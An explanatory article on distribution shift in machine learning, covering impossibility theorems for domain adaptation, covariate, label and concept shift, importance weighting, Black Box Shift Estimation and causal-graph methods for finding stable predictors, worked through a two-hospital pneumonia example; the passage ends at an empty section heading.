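# Assumptions about distribution shift in machine learning: causal graphs, covariate, label and concept shift, and unobserved confounders

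## Why generalizing to a new distribution requires an assumption

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in a model's training data and the one in the data people later use it on. The inputs, X, are what the model receives, such as an image, a sentence or a row of measurements. The label, Y, is what the model should predict from them. Much of the theory assumes that training cases and later cases come independently from one fixed distribution. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data. That average is a fair guide to the error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution.

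Suppose engineers train a diagnostic model at hospital A and install it at hospital B. X is a patient's recorded findings, such as symptoms, blood values and a chest X-ray, and Y is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The model trains on data from hospital A's distribution, called the source distribution p, and has to work on hospital B's, called the target distribution q. Each hospital is a domain (or environment), a setting with its own distribution. A domain can also be a state or a year, and a variable E records which domain a case belongs to. The two hospitals' distributions may differ because hospital B has older patients, a different scanner, or doctors who define pneumonia more strictly.

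How much the engineers can do about this depends on what data B has supplied. In domain adaptation, they have some target data, typically B's patient records without confirmed diagnoses. In domain generalization, they have no target data. They have records from hospitals A, C and D, know which hospital each record came from, and must produce a model for a hospital they have not seen. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, between access to unlabelled test data and reliance on domain labels during training. Neither setting usually includes labelled target data.

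### A target that looks the same until the labels arrive

Suppose B's patients have the same distribution of findings as A's, but the probability of disease given those findings is reversed, so that q(y|x) = 1 − p(y|x). Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, uses this case to show why "the test distribution differs from the training distribution" is too broad a definition to be useful. A model that is right 90 percent of the time at A is right only 10 percent of the time at B. No one could detect the reversal from B's unlabelled records, because they have the same distribution as A's.

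Suppose hospital B could either match hospital A or have the labels reversed. Whatever a classifier predicts for a patient, its chances of error in these two cases add up to 1. Its overall error rates therefore also add up to 1, so in at least one case it does no better than a coin toss. A better training algorithm can't avoid this, because any algorithm receives the same data in both cases.

Nobody expects pneumonia to work backwards in the next town, of course. But anyone who dismisses the example on those grounds has made an assumption about how A and B differ, and the interesting question is how strong such an assumption has to be. The answer from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, is that some natural ones are too weak. They study an algorithm that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and they consider three conditions:

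- the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), is the same in both domains (covariate shift);
- the two input distributions are close, by a measure suited to the class of classifiers in use;
- some single classifier in that class has low error in both domains.

The first condition sounds like the one that matters. Yet the first and second together guarantee nothing, and neither do the first and third.

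The first pair fails in an example where the only input is the level of one blood marker, on a scale from 0 to 1. A's laboratory records only odd multiples of some tiny step, and B's records only even multiples. Every patient at A is healthy, while at B either every patient is healthy or every patient is ill. With a small enough step, the input distributions are as close as one likes, because any interval of marker levels contains nearly the same share of patients in both hospitals. Covariate shift holds in either case, because no exact level occurs in both hospitals and so no level has two different labels. The data are also the same in either case, so the two error rates again sum to 1. Formally, for every algorithm and every pair of sample sizes, there is a labelling of the target that meets both conditions and on which, with probability at least one half, the algorithm errs at least half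 the time.

The other pair fails when the target lies in a region where the source has little data. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same source data and the same unlabelled target data. In the first, ordinary ERM gets every target case wrong, while retraining on source cases reweighted to resemble the target gets nearly all of them right. In the second, the results are reversed. Covariate shift holds only in the first task, and a learner cannot tell from the available data which task it faces.

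The second and third conditions together are sufficient, by an earlier result that the paper cites, and even plain ERM works when both hold. But the third condition concerns the target labels, which are missing.

Real hospitals share many kinds of patient, whereas the odd and even multiples don't overlap at all. But the 2010 paper points out that the problem remains when the missing points are given a very small weight, because an overlap that almost never shows up in a finite sample is of little use. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a follow-up by Ben-David and Urner, supports this by showing that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled target cases. These are worst-case results, and the 2010 paper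 acknowledges that adaptation often works in practice, but they rule out a guarantee drawn from the data alone.

The same argument applies in other settings. A popular strategy is to learn features that have similar distributions in both domains and give low error on the source. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, constructs a simple case where the features meet both conditions and adaptation still fails. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers a less ambitious task, checking whether a system's failure rate after deployment exceeds a tolerance. If the share of deployment cases unlike anything in the baseline data is larger than that tolerance, a safe system and an unsafe one can produce identical data. A test then can't flag the unsafe system more often than its permitted false-alarm rate.

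Domain generalization, where no target inputs are available, is no easier. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) cites an earlier proof that generalization is impossible even in a simple linear setting unless the causal features take overlapping values across domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) studies models that output a set of candidate labels and gives negative results for unrestricted domains. Under restrictions, it shows that with enough training domains, a linear predictor that meets its recall target in all of them will rarely miss that target in a new domain from the same population. Sharing a population is also an assumption, and it means Hospital B has to be the sort of hospital that could have been in the training set.

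### Two ways to write one distribution

Any assumption about what changes needs a way to take the joint distribution apart. There are two obvious ones:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The first factorization starts with how common each set of findings is, then gives the chance of disease for a patient who has them. The second starts with how common the disease is, then gives the findings typical of sick and healthy patients. Both always hold, by the definition of conditional probability. They stop being interchangeable once we assume that one factor stays fixed while the other changes.

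For example, let X record whether an opacity is present (1) or absent (0) on the X-ray. Suppose that at both hospitals an opacity appears in 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of the others, and that the hospitals differ only in that pneumonia is more common at B.

| | Hospital A (source) | Hospital B (target) |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1), share with pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| P(X=1\|Y=1), opacity if ill | 0.80 | 0.80 |
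| P(X=1\|Y=0), opacity if not ill | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(X=1), share with an opacity | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| P(Y=1\|X=1), ill if opacity | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Only P(Y) changes in the second factorization, but both factors change in the first. A model trained at A to give a patient with an opacity a 47 percent chance of pneumonia is therefore badly off at B. Whether only one factor changes depends on the factorization, so choosing the factorization is part of the assumption.

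### Reading a causal graph

Knowledge of how the data came about might justify the choice, and such knowledge is usually drawn as a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a variable to each one that it directly influences. The variable at the tail of an arrow is the parent, and the one at the head is its child. A variable's descendants are all those that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, stresses that whoever draws a graph asserts which paths are absent as well as which are present.

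A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. Paths are built from three patterns, and Glymour (2026) gives everyday examples of each in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*.

In a chain, exercise → cholesterol → heart attack, the first variable affects the last through the middle one. Exercise and heart attacks are therefore associated, but this path contributes nothing to the association among people with the same cholesterol. In a fork, diet ← income → exercise, diet and exercise are associated because income affects both, and the association disappears among people with the same income. Comparing only cases that share a value of a variable is called conditioning on that variable.

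A collider has the arrows reversed, as in diet → weight ← exercise. If income is held fixed, diet and exercise are unrelated. But among people who also have the same weight, those who hardly exercise will tend to eat less, since otherwise they would weigh more. Conditioning on weight creates this association. The same thing often happens in medical data. Gallbladder inflammation and diabetes both put people in hospital, so they can look negatively related among inpatients even if they are unrelated in the general population.

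When we condition on a set of variables, a path of any length is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in the set. Otherwise the path is open. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the set.

The income in the fork is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables associated whether or not either affects the other. If nobody has recorded it, it is an unobserved confounder, written U. Because of confounding, we need to distinguish observing X from setting it. P(Y|X=x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y|do(x)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the distribution Y would have if someone set X to x, overriding its usual causes. In the graph, this intervention deletes the arrows into X.

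Glymour retells a 1986 study of kidney stones in which conditioning on a treatment and intervening to assign it give different results. Open surgery cleared 93.1 percent of small stones and 73.0 percent of large ones, while a newer, less invasive treatment cleared 86.7 and 68.8 percent. Yet over all patients surgery had the lower success rate, 78.0 percent against 82.6, because doctors tended to give the newer treatment to patients with small stones, which are easier to clear. To estimate the success rate under do(surgery), one weights surgery's rates for small and large stones by their shares among all 700 patients, 51 and 49 percent. If stone size is the only confounder, this gives about 83 percent for surgery, and the same weighting gives about 78 percent for the newer treatment.

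In a causal graph, the joint distribution is the product, over all variables, of P(variable | its parents). Each term describes a mechanism, the process that produces the variable from its direct causes. The graph X → Y therefore gives the factorization P(X) P(Y|X), and Y → X gives P(Y) P(X|Y). If the label Y is the patient's true disease status, Y → X is the natural choice, because pneumonia causes opacities. If Y is instead what the radiologist wrote after looking at the image, the graph is X → Y. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged, and a change of hospital often looks like an intervention that somebody else has made. For example, hospital B bought a new scanner, which changed the process that turns lungs into images but not the frequency of pneumonia.

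### Two families of assumption

Michel divides the existing ways of classifying shifts into two schools. The first, which he calls "mechanistic", describes mathematically how the distribution changes by specifying which factor changes and which stays fixed. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed; under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed, as in the table above; under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Assuming a particular type of shift makes theory possible and can justify a specific correction, such as reweighting the training cases under covariate shift. But a doctor at hospital B has no direct way of knowing whether P(X|Y) stayed fixed.

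Michel's "causal" school sorts shifts by the real-world event that explains why the two distributions differ, such as the passage of time or a change in how someone collected the data. The doctor can often identify such an event, for example a new scanner or the closure of the clinic down the road. This approach is looser than a causal graph, because knowing that the scanner is new has no mathematical consequences until someone specifies what the scanner affects. Graph-based assumptions also start from why the distributions differ, but they specify what each change affects. One draws the mechanisms as a graph, adds an arrow from E into each variable whose mechanism differs between domains, and uses the blocked and open paths to determine what must remain the same, including any distribution of Y that could serve as a stable predictor.

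Ben-David and colleagues proposed three tests for such an assumption: a domain expert should be able to judge whether it holds, it should be possible to state precisely, and it should be strong enough to yield a guarantee. They thought very few of the assumptions then in use passed. Explicit shift models can be stated precisely, but the 2010 theorems show that they don't always yield guarantees. Causal graphs are closer to what an expert knows, but they require much more of that knowledge. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moment Alignment* that real shifts rarely fit the pure types, and that causal structure is often too restrictive to assume and hard to verify because of unobserved confounders. They try to avoid both kinds of assumption, but their bound on the target error still requires the target to be a weighted mixture of the source domains.

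## Stating the change as covariate, label or concept shift

Each explicit shift model is named after the factor that changes, but any correction depends on the factor that stays fixed. This is P(Y|X) under covariate shift and P(X|Y) under label shift, and the engineers can carry it over from hospital A to hospital B. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, and the engineers have no specific factor that they can assume is the same at both hospitals.

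Authors don't use these names consistently. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) uses "covariate shift" for any change in the distribution of the inputs given their direct causes, such as one caused by a new camera, even if other things change too. It uses "label shift" for a change in the distribution of the label given its direct causes, which includes both a rise in disease and a new way of assigning diagnoses. It calls a shift "exclusive" if only P(X) or only P(Y) changes.

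The corrections need the exclusive versions. An engineer who compares the unlabelled records of A and B may see that B's patients have different findings, and may report a covariate shift. The comparison shows that P(X) changes, but the correction relies on only P(X) changing, which the comparison doesn't show.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption when the label is a person's response to the inputs. Suppose Y is what a radiologist writes after looking at a patient's X-ray and age. If radiologists at both hospitals follow the same guidelines but hospital B has older patients, P(X) differs while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, also recommends assuming covariate shift when the inputs cause the label.

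The standard correction is importance weighting, which most of the literature traces to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Let ℓ(x, y) be the model's loss on a case, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over the target distribution is

E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) q(y|x) ℓ(x, y)

= Σ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x, y)

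= Σ p(x) p(y|x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x, y)

= E_p[w(X) ℓ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The step to the second line uses the covariate shift assumption. The step to the third multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is. The last line is an average over source cases, for which the engineers have labels. Its weights depend only on inputs, which the engineers have from both hospitals.

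Suppose the hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients, and the model makes more mistakes on old patients than on young ones.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at A (source) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients at B (target) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weight, q(x)/p(x) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 25% |

At A the model errs on 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 percent of patients. Weighting the same records gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 × 25 = 17 percent, which is the error rate to expect at B. The engineers can calculate this before B has confirmed any diagnoses. They can also use the weights to train a model, by minimizing the weighted average loss, or to choose between models in cross-validation.

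One can find the weights by counting when there are only two age groups, but not when the inputs are X-rays, because no image occurs twice. The textbook instead suggests pooling equal numbers of inputs from the two hospitals and training a classifier to tell which hospital each came from. In a pool of 1,000 patients from each, 200 of the old patients come from A and 600 from B. The classifier therefore gives odds of 3 to 1 that an old patient comes from B, so the weight is 3. For a young patient the odds are 400 to 800, so the weight is 0.5. The textbook also suggests capping the weights at some constant, so that no single record counts for too much.

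The weighting requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is. If A never treats anyone over 90, its records don't show how well the model will do on B's patients over 90. The formula would put infinite weight on records that don't exist, and in practice the weighted average leaves these patients out. If they make up a tenth of B's patients, the estimate describes only the other nine tenths, and you can't tell this from the estimate alone.

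Some standard examples of covariate shift fail on this point. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that learns from photographs and then has to classify cartoons. P(Y|X) may well be fixed there, but no weighting of photographs produces a cartoon. The textbook also describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men, which had blood from sick patients and used university students as healthy controls. It describes the likely result as extreme covariate shift, which conventional methods probably couldn't correct. But covariate shift wasn't the only problem. Because the startup picked its subjects by disease status, older men in its data were almost certain to be ill, so P(Y|X) was wrong as well.

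### What the weights cost

Even with good overlap, weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few records. In the age example, 200 old patients out of 1,000 have to represent 60 percent of B. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 800 records have a weight of 0.5 and 200 have a weight of 3, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,000, so the 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 500 unweighted ones. This is a rule of thumb because it ignores how the model's errors are distributed across the records.

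Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect the rule to the Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂, which measures how far the target inputs are from the source inputs. As the sample grows, n_eff/n converges to exp(−D₂). D₂ is the logarithm of the average weight among target cases. In the example, that average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2, so exp(−D₂) is again one half. An existing bound on the gap between a model's true target error and its weighted training error is proportional to 1/√(n_eff/n), so halving n_eff/n increases the bound by about 41 percent.

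They also prove that adding inputs can never raise this limiting share, and it can fall very fast. Suppose the hospitals also differ in an administrative code that is unrelated to disease or age, and that its two values happen to occur in the same proportions as young and old. The 1,000 records are then worth about 250, and with ten independent inputs of this kind they are worth about one.

Most of that loss is avoidable, because a code with no bearing on the label needs no correction. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) learn a short summary of the inputs from the source labels, estimate the weights for that summary alone, and then train the weighted predictor on it. Suppose there are D raw inputs and d numbers in the summary, and β measures the smoothness of the functions being estimated. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper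 bound on the excess error shrinks with the sample size n like n^(−β/(2β+d)), instead of n^(−β/(2β+D)) for the raw inputs. With β = 2, D = 100 and d = 5, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with the summary and about 4.5 quadrillion times as much without it. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove that weighting on the raw inputs needs that much data. On six synthetic and real datasets, combining the summary with the weights gave the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

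The improved rate requires a summary that keeps everything relevant to the label. Suppose the summary drops age, which helps predict disease. Then a patient at A and a patient at B with the same summary have different chances of disease, because B's patient is probably older. Covariate shift still holds for the full inputs but not for the summary, so weights on the summary no longer give the target error. Jiao and colleagues include this loss of information as a term in their general bound.

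Whether to use weights during training depends on the model. Shimodaira showed that, in large samples, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is the best weight if the chosen family of models can't express the true relation, and equal weights are best if it can. Suppose risk rises with age along a curve and the engineers fit a straight line. The best line for a young population differs from the best line for an old one, so they should weight. If they fit the right kind of curve, then with enough data from A they would get the same curve with or without weights, and weighting only makes the estimate less precise. The case for weighted training therefore weakens as models become more flexible, though estimating the error at B still requires weights.

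Moderate samples fall between these extremes, and one compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the weights 0.5 and 3 become 0.71 and 1.73. The effective sample size rises from 500 to about 830, but old patients make up only 38 percent of the weighted sample instead of the correct 60 percent. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a regression for each of several values of λ and average the fits, in proportions estimated from the data. If the model is misspecified, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of those fits. If the model is correct, a suitable penalty moves the average towards ordinary unweighted regression. The theory covers only linear regression on a fixed list of features.

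Much of the theory also assumes that the weights are bounded or known exactly. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points this out and proposes to do without both assumptions. Unbounded weights arise in ordinary cases. If a blood value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 at both hospitals, with mean 0 at A and 1 at B, the weight is exp(x − ½), which grows without limit as x increases.

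### Label shift and Black Box Shift Estimation

Label shift fits tasks in which the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5 percent of patients. Since the classifier is the same, the patient population must have changed. An outbreak would explain this, because it makes more people ill without changing how the illness looks. The true rate of pneumonia may differ from 5 percent, however, because the classifier misses some cases and flags some patients who don't have the disease.

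Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), recovers the true share from the classifier's error rates. Write ŷ for its prediction. Because ŷ depends on the true label only through the inputs, a fixed P(X|Y) implies that P(ŷ|Y) is fixed too. Therefore

q(ŷ) = Σ_y q(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y).

The engineers can estimate q(ŷ) from B's unlabelled records and p(ŷ|y) from held-out labelled records from A, which leaves q(y) as the only unknown.

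Suppose they train on a balanced set from A, in which half the patients have pneumonia. On the held-out records the classifier flags 80 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. At B it flags 24 percent. If π is the share of B's patients who are ill, then

0.24 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (0.24 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.2.

With more than two classes, there is one such equation per class, and the error rates form a confusion matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of predicting class i when the true class is j. The solution is q(y) = C⁻¹ q(ŷ), as given in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025).

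BBSE has two requirements besides label shift. First, every class present at B must occur in A's data, which is the counterpart of overlap in the inputs. Second, the matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this only requires the classifier to flag ill patients at a different rate from healthy ones. The classifier can otherwise be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated (its stated probabilities don't match the actual frequencies).

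A bad classifier costs precision, however. The example divides by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes 1.4 points in π. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2 it would become 10 points. The general error bound has the same shape. For n labelled source cases, m unlabelled target cases and k classes, the squared error in the weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) is at most a constant times

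(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint probabilities p(ŷ, y). If the classifier can't tell two classes apart, σ is zero and the method breaks down. One can then merge the two classes, or use the classifier's probabilities in place of its final decisions. The term ‖w‖² grows with the size of the shift, so Lipton and colleagues advise anyone who can choose the training cases to include equal numbers from every class. Sampling error can also produce a negative weight for a class that is rare in the target, and they set such weights to zero.

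In experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, BBSE's error appeared to fall faster with sample size than that of an older kernel method, which the researchers couldn't run on more than about 8,000 images. But they created the shifts by resampling the classes, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold.

If label shift does not hold, BBSE still produces an estimate, but it can be wrong. Suppose B has a new scanner that doubles the false-positive rate to 20 percent. A flagged share of 24 percent then corresponds to a true prevalence of about 7 percent, but the engineers would calculate 20 percent because they use the false-positive rate from A.

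### Correcting the predictions

Once the engineers know the new prevalence, they can retrain with weights w(y), which in the example are 0.4 for ill patients and 1.6 for healthy ones. They can also keep the model and adjust its output. Since P(X|Y) hasn't changed, Bayes' rule gives

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ_y′ w(y′) p(y′|x).

If the model gives a patient a 0.6 chance of pneumonia, the corrected chance is 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.4) = 0.24/0.88, or about 0.27. The evidence from the X-ray is unchanged, but the disease is less common at B than in the training set. A doctor who treats above 50 percent would therefore no longer treat this patient. Unlike BBSE itself, this adjustment needs calibrated probabilities, because it treats 0.6 as the patient's true chance of pneumonia under the training distribution.

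The same formula can also be used to estimate the prevalence by maximum likelihood. An expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from the source prevalence, corrects every target patient's probability, takes the average as the new prevalence, and repeats. Suppose the only information about each patient is whether the classifier flagged them. At a prevalence of one half, a flagged patient has an 89 percent chance of being ill and an unflagged one 18 percent. Averaging over B's patients gives 35 percent. The next two rounds give 28 and 24 percent, and the estimates converge to 20 percent, which matches BBSE's estimate. With full probabilities, EM can use the difference between a patient at 0.55 and one at 0.95, which BBSE ignores when it works from yes-or-no predictions. But as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains, EM assumes that the classifier outputs the true source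 probabilities p(y|x).

Newer estimators are meant to improve on both. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, updates the estimated class shares after each target case. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, and it consistently beat EM at several levels of calibration and shift. The tests used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends.

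If the label is a quantity, such as days in hospital, the weight q(y)/p(y) is a curve instead of a short list of numbers. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes estimating this curve as an ill-posed integral equation. The engineers see the distribution of labels only through the inputs, which blur it, and undoing the blur can turn small errors in the data into large errors in the curve. Earlier work on the best achievable accuracy assumed the true ratio was known. The 2026 paper analyses how well one can estimate the ratio from a finite sample, and how the error affects the weighted regression.

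### Choosing between covariate shift and label shift

The choice of assumption can matter more than the choice of estimator. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 17 percent of A's patients and 31 percent of B's had an opacity on the X-ray. At A, 10 percent of patients had pneumonia, including 47 percent of those with an opacity and about 2.4 percent of those without. Covariate shift assumes that these last two percentages are the same at B, so B's prevalence is 0.31 × 0.47 + 0.69 × 0.024, or about 16 percent. Label shift assumes instead that 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of those without it show an opacity at both hospitals, so B's prevalence is (0.31 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 30 percent.

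Both calculations are correct, and both fit B's unlabelled records perfectly. If B is in the middle of an outbreak, the right answer is 30 percent, but if Y is a radiologist's verdict on the image and B gets more patients with opacities, the right answer is 16 percent. To choose between them, the engineers have to know how the labels are produced, which a causal graph records.

Covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input determines the label, as in photographs where nobody could mistake a cat for a dog. Suppose cats rise from 50 to 80 percent of the photographs, while the distribution of pictures within each class stays the same. This is label shift, but P(Y|X) also stays fixed, because each picture belongs to its class with probability 1 however common cats are. The two kinds of weight also agree, since q(x)/p(x) = q(cat)/p(cat) = 1.6 for any picture of a cat. Dive into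 Deep Learning recommends the label shift methods in such cases, because it is easier to estimate one number per class than a ratio over all possible images. Covariate shift can still hold without label shift. For example, if kittens become more common among the cat pictures, P(X|Y) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed.

Often neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption holds. Lipton and colleagues say in an appendix that both fail whenever an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the label, although label shift may still be a good approximation. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same objection.

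### Concept shift

Under concept shift, the same input can call for a different label. Dive into Deep Learning uses the term for changes in what a label means, and its examples include diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles and regional names for soft drinks in the United States. A hospital adopting a stricter definition of pneumonia is another example.

Unlabelled target data alone cannot correct for concept shift. Suppose B's patients have exactly the same findings as A's, but under B's stricter definition only 30 percent of patients with an opacity count as having pneumonia, against 47 percent at A. A classifier trained to tell the two hospitals' records apart cannot do so, so every importance weight is 1. The pneumonia classifier flags the same share of patients at both hospitals, so BBSE estimates no change in prevalence. Both methods therefore leave the model unchanged,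 even though it is wrong about a large group of B's patients. As with Michel's reversed labels, q(x) does not constrain q(y|x) unless an assumption connects them.

Label shift is such an assumption. Most label shifts are also concept shifts by the definition above, because a change in prevalence usually changes P(Y|X). In the opacity example, P(Y|X) rises from 47 to 77 percent. But label shift multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor, so the engineers need to estimate only one number, and B's unlabelled records are enough for that. A stricter definition of disease may lower the odds only for patients with a mild opacity. The engineers couldn't estimate that change without labels unless they knew its pattern in advance.

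Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use the term "concept shift" differently. Their survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduces "concept/semantic shift" as the appearance of new classes after training, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, but formally defines it as a change in P(Y|X). These are separate problems. If the source contains nothing like a fox, it has no P(Y|X) for fox pictures that could have changed. The problem is missing overlap, and where the inputs don't overlap, the data can't show whether P(Y|X) changed. The two problems also need different remedies. The classifier should decline to label the fox, and the survey accordingly calls for models that can reject inputs as well as generalize. But when a hospital changes its definition of pneumonia, its patients still resemble those in the training data, and declining to classify them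 would not help.

Such a hospital needs labels. To estimate the new 30 percent to within about five percentage points, at the usual 95 percent confidence, B would have to confirm the diagnosis of roughly 320 patients with an opacity, and do the same for every other group of patients whose risk might have changed. Dive into Deep Learning says that when the task changes abruptly, there is little alternative to collecting new labels and training from scratch, but that such cases are rare. More often the relation drifts slowly, as when advertisers replace old products with new ones. A few more training steps on recent labelled data can then keep an existing model up to date.

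## Stating the change as a causal graph

Even when P(Y|X) differs between two hospitals, some of the inputs may predict the label in the same way at both. A causal graph can help identify those inputs.

### Finding a stable set of inputs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the graph of the inputs and the label.
2. For each variable, ask whether the process that produces it might differ between domains. If so, draw an arrow to it from E, the variable that records the domain.
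3. Look for a set Z of inputs that blocks every path between E and Y.
4. Train the model on Z alone.

If Z blocks every path between the domain variable E and Y, then Y is independent of E given Z. P(Y|Z) is then the same in every domain, so a model that learns it at hospital A can use it at hospital B. In Schrouff and colleagues' notation, an arrow from E means only that a mechanism could change. Engineers make their assumption by leaving arrows out, since a missing arrow means that the mechanism stays the same.

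In the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, X₁ is whether a patient smokes, Y is pneumonia and X₂ is an opacity on the X-ray. Hospital B has a new scanner, which adds the edge E → X₂, where E is the hospital. The only path between E and Y is then E → X₂ ← Y, on which X₂ is a collider. A model that uses only X₁ leaves this path blocked, so P(Y|X₁) is stable across hospitals, but conditioning on X₂ opens the path and makes P(Y|X₁, X₂) unstable.

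Suppose that at both hospitals, 30 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have pneumonia, and opacities appear in 80 percent of patients with pneumonia. Among those without it, opacities appear in 10 percent at A but 20 percent at B, because the new scanner gives more false positives.

| Chance of pneumonia | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 30% | 30% |
| Non-smoker | 10% | 10% |
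| Smoker with an opacity | 77% | 63% |
| Non-smoker with an opacity | 47% | 31% |

An opacity is weaker evidence at B because more healthy patients have one. P(X), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all change, so this is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift. One could call it a concept shift, but the engineers couldn't tell from that name that they can still rely on smoking.

Sometimes the model needs an extra input instead of fewer. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a model of the risk of death from pneumonia, which learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so it would have been used on patients who hadn't yet received that care, and would have wrongly rated those with asthma as low-risk.

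In the graph, asthma influences admission to intensive care, which influences death, and the admission policy is the mechanism that changes. If intensive care is not one of the model's inputs, the path E → intensive care → death is open. Conditioning on intensive care blocks this path, but it also opens the path E → intensive care ← asthma → death, because intensive care is a collider between E and asthma. Asthma therefore has to be an input too, which blocks the second path.

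With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and several may be stable. The engineers would normally choose the stable set with the lowest error at A. But if E has an arrow directly into Y, no set of inputs can block it.

### What stability costs

A stable predictor can be inaccurate. In the smoking example, it never assigns anyone more than a 30 percent chance of pneumonia, so if it has to give a yes-or-no prediction, it classifies every patient as healthy. If half the patients smoke, its error rate is 20 percent at both hospitals. A model trained at A on both inputs classifies smokers with an opacity as ill and everyone else as healthy. Its error rate is 11.5 percent at A and 15 percent at B, so it makes fewer errors than the stable model even at B, where its probabilities are wrong. The new scanner's false-positive rate would have to exceed about 34 percent before the stable model made fewer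 errors.

The graph shows which mechanism changes but not by how much. Using only a stable set protects the engineers against any new scanner, including one that produces opacities at random, but they give up some predictive accuracy even if the real change is small.

Subbaswamy and colleagues measured this trade-off on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, with the four seasons as domains. They trained one model to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and another from humidity and wind speed alone, which an automated search had selected as a stable set. In the season used for training, the median squared error was 37 for the full model and 41 for the stable one. In the other seasons the full model was still better on average, at 51 against 58, but its errors varied much more, with a range of 105 against 35.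 These results favour the stable model if the worst season matters most and the full model if the typical one does. But nobody knew the true graph, and the search used held-out data from every season, including the target seasons.

Stability also doesn't guarantee a constant error rate. P(Y|Z) is fixed, but P(Z) may change, and some patients are harder to classify than others. In the earlier covariate shift example, the error rate rose from 9 to 17 percent only because B's patients were older. However, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable predictor has a constant mean squared error in linear models with normally distributed noise, where outcomes vary equally widely around every prediction.

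### When no set of inputs is stable

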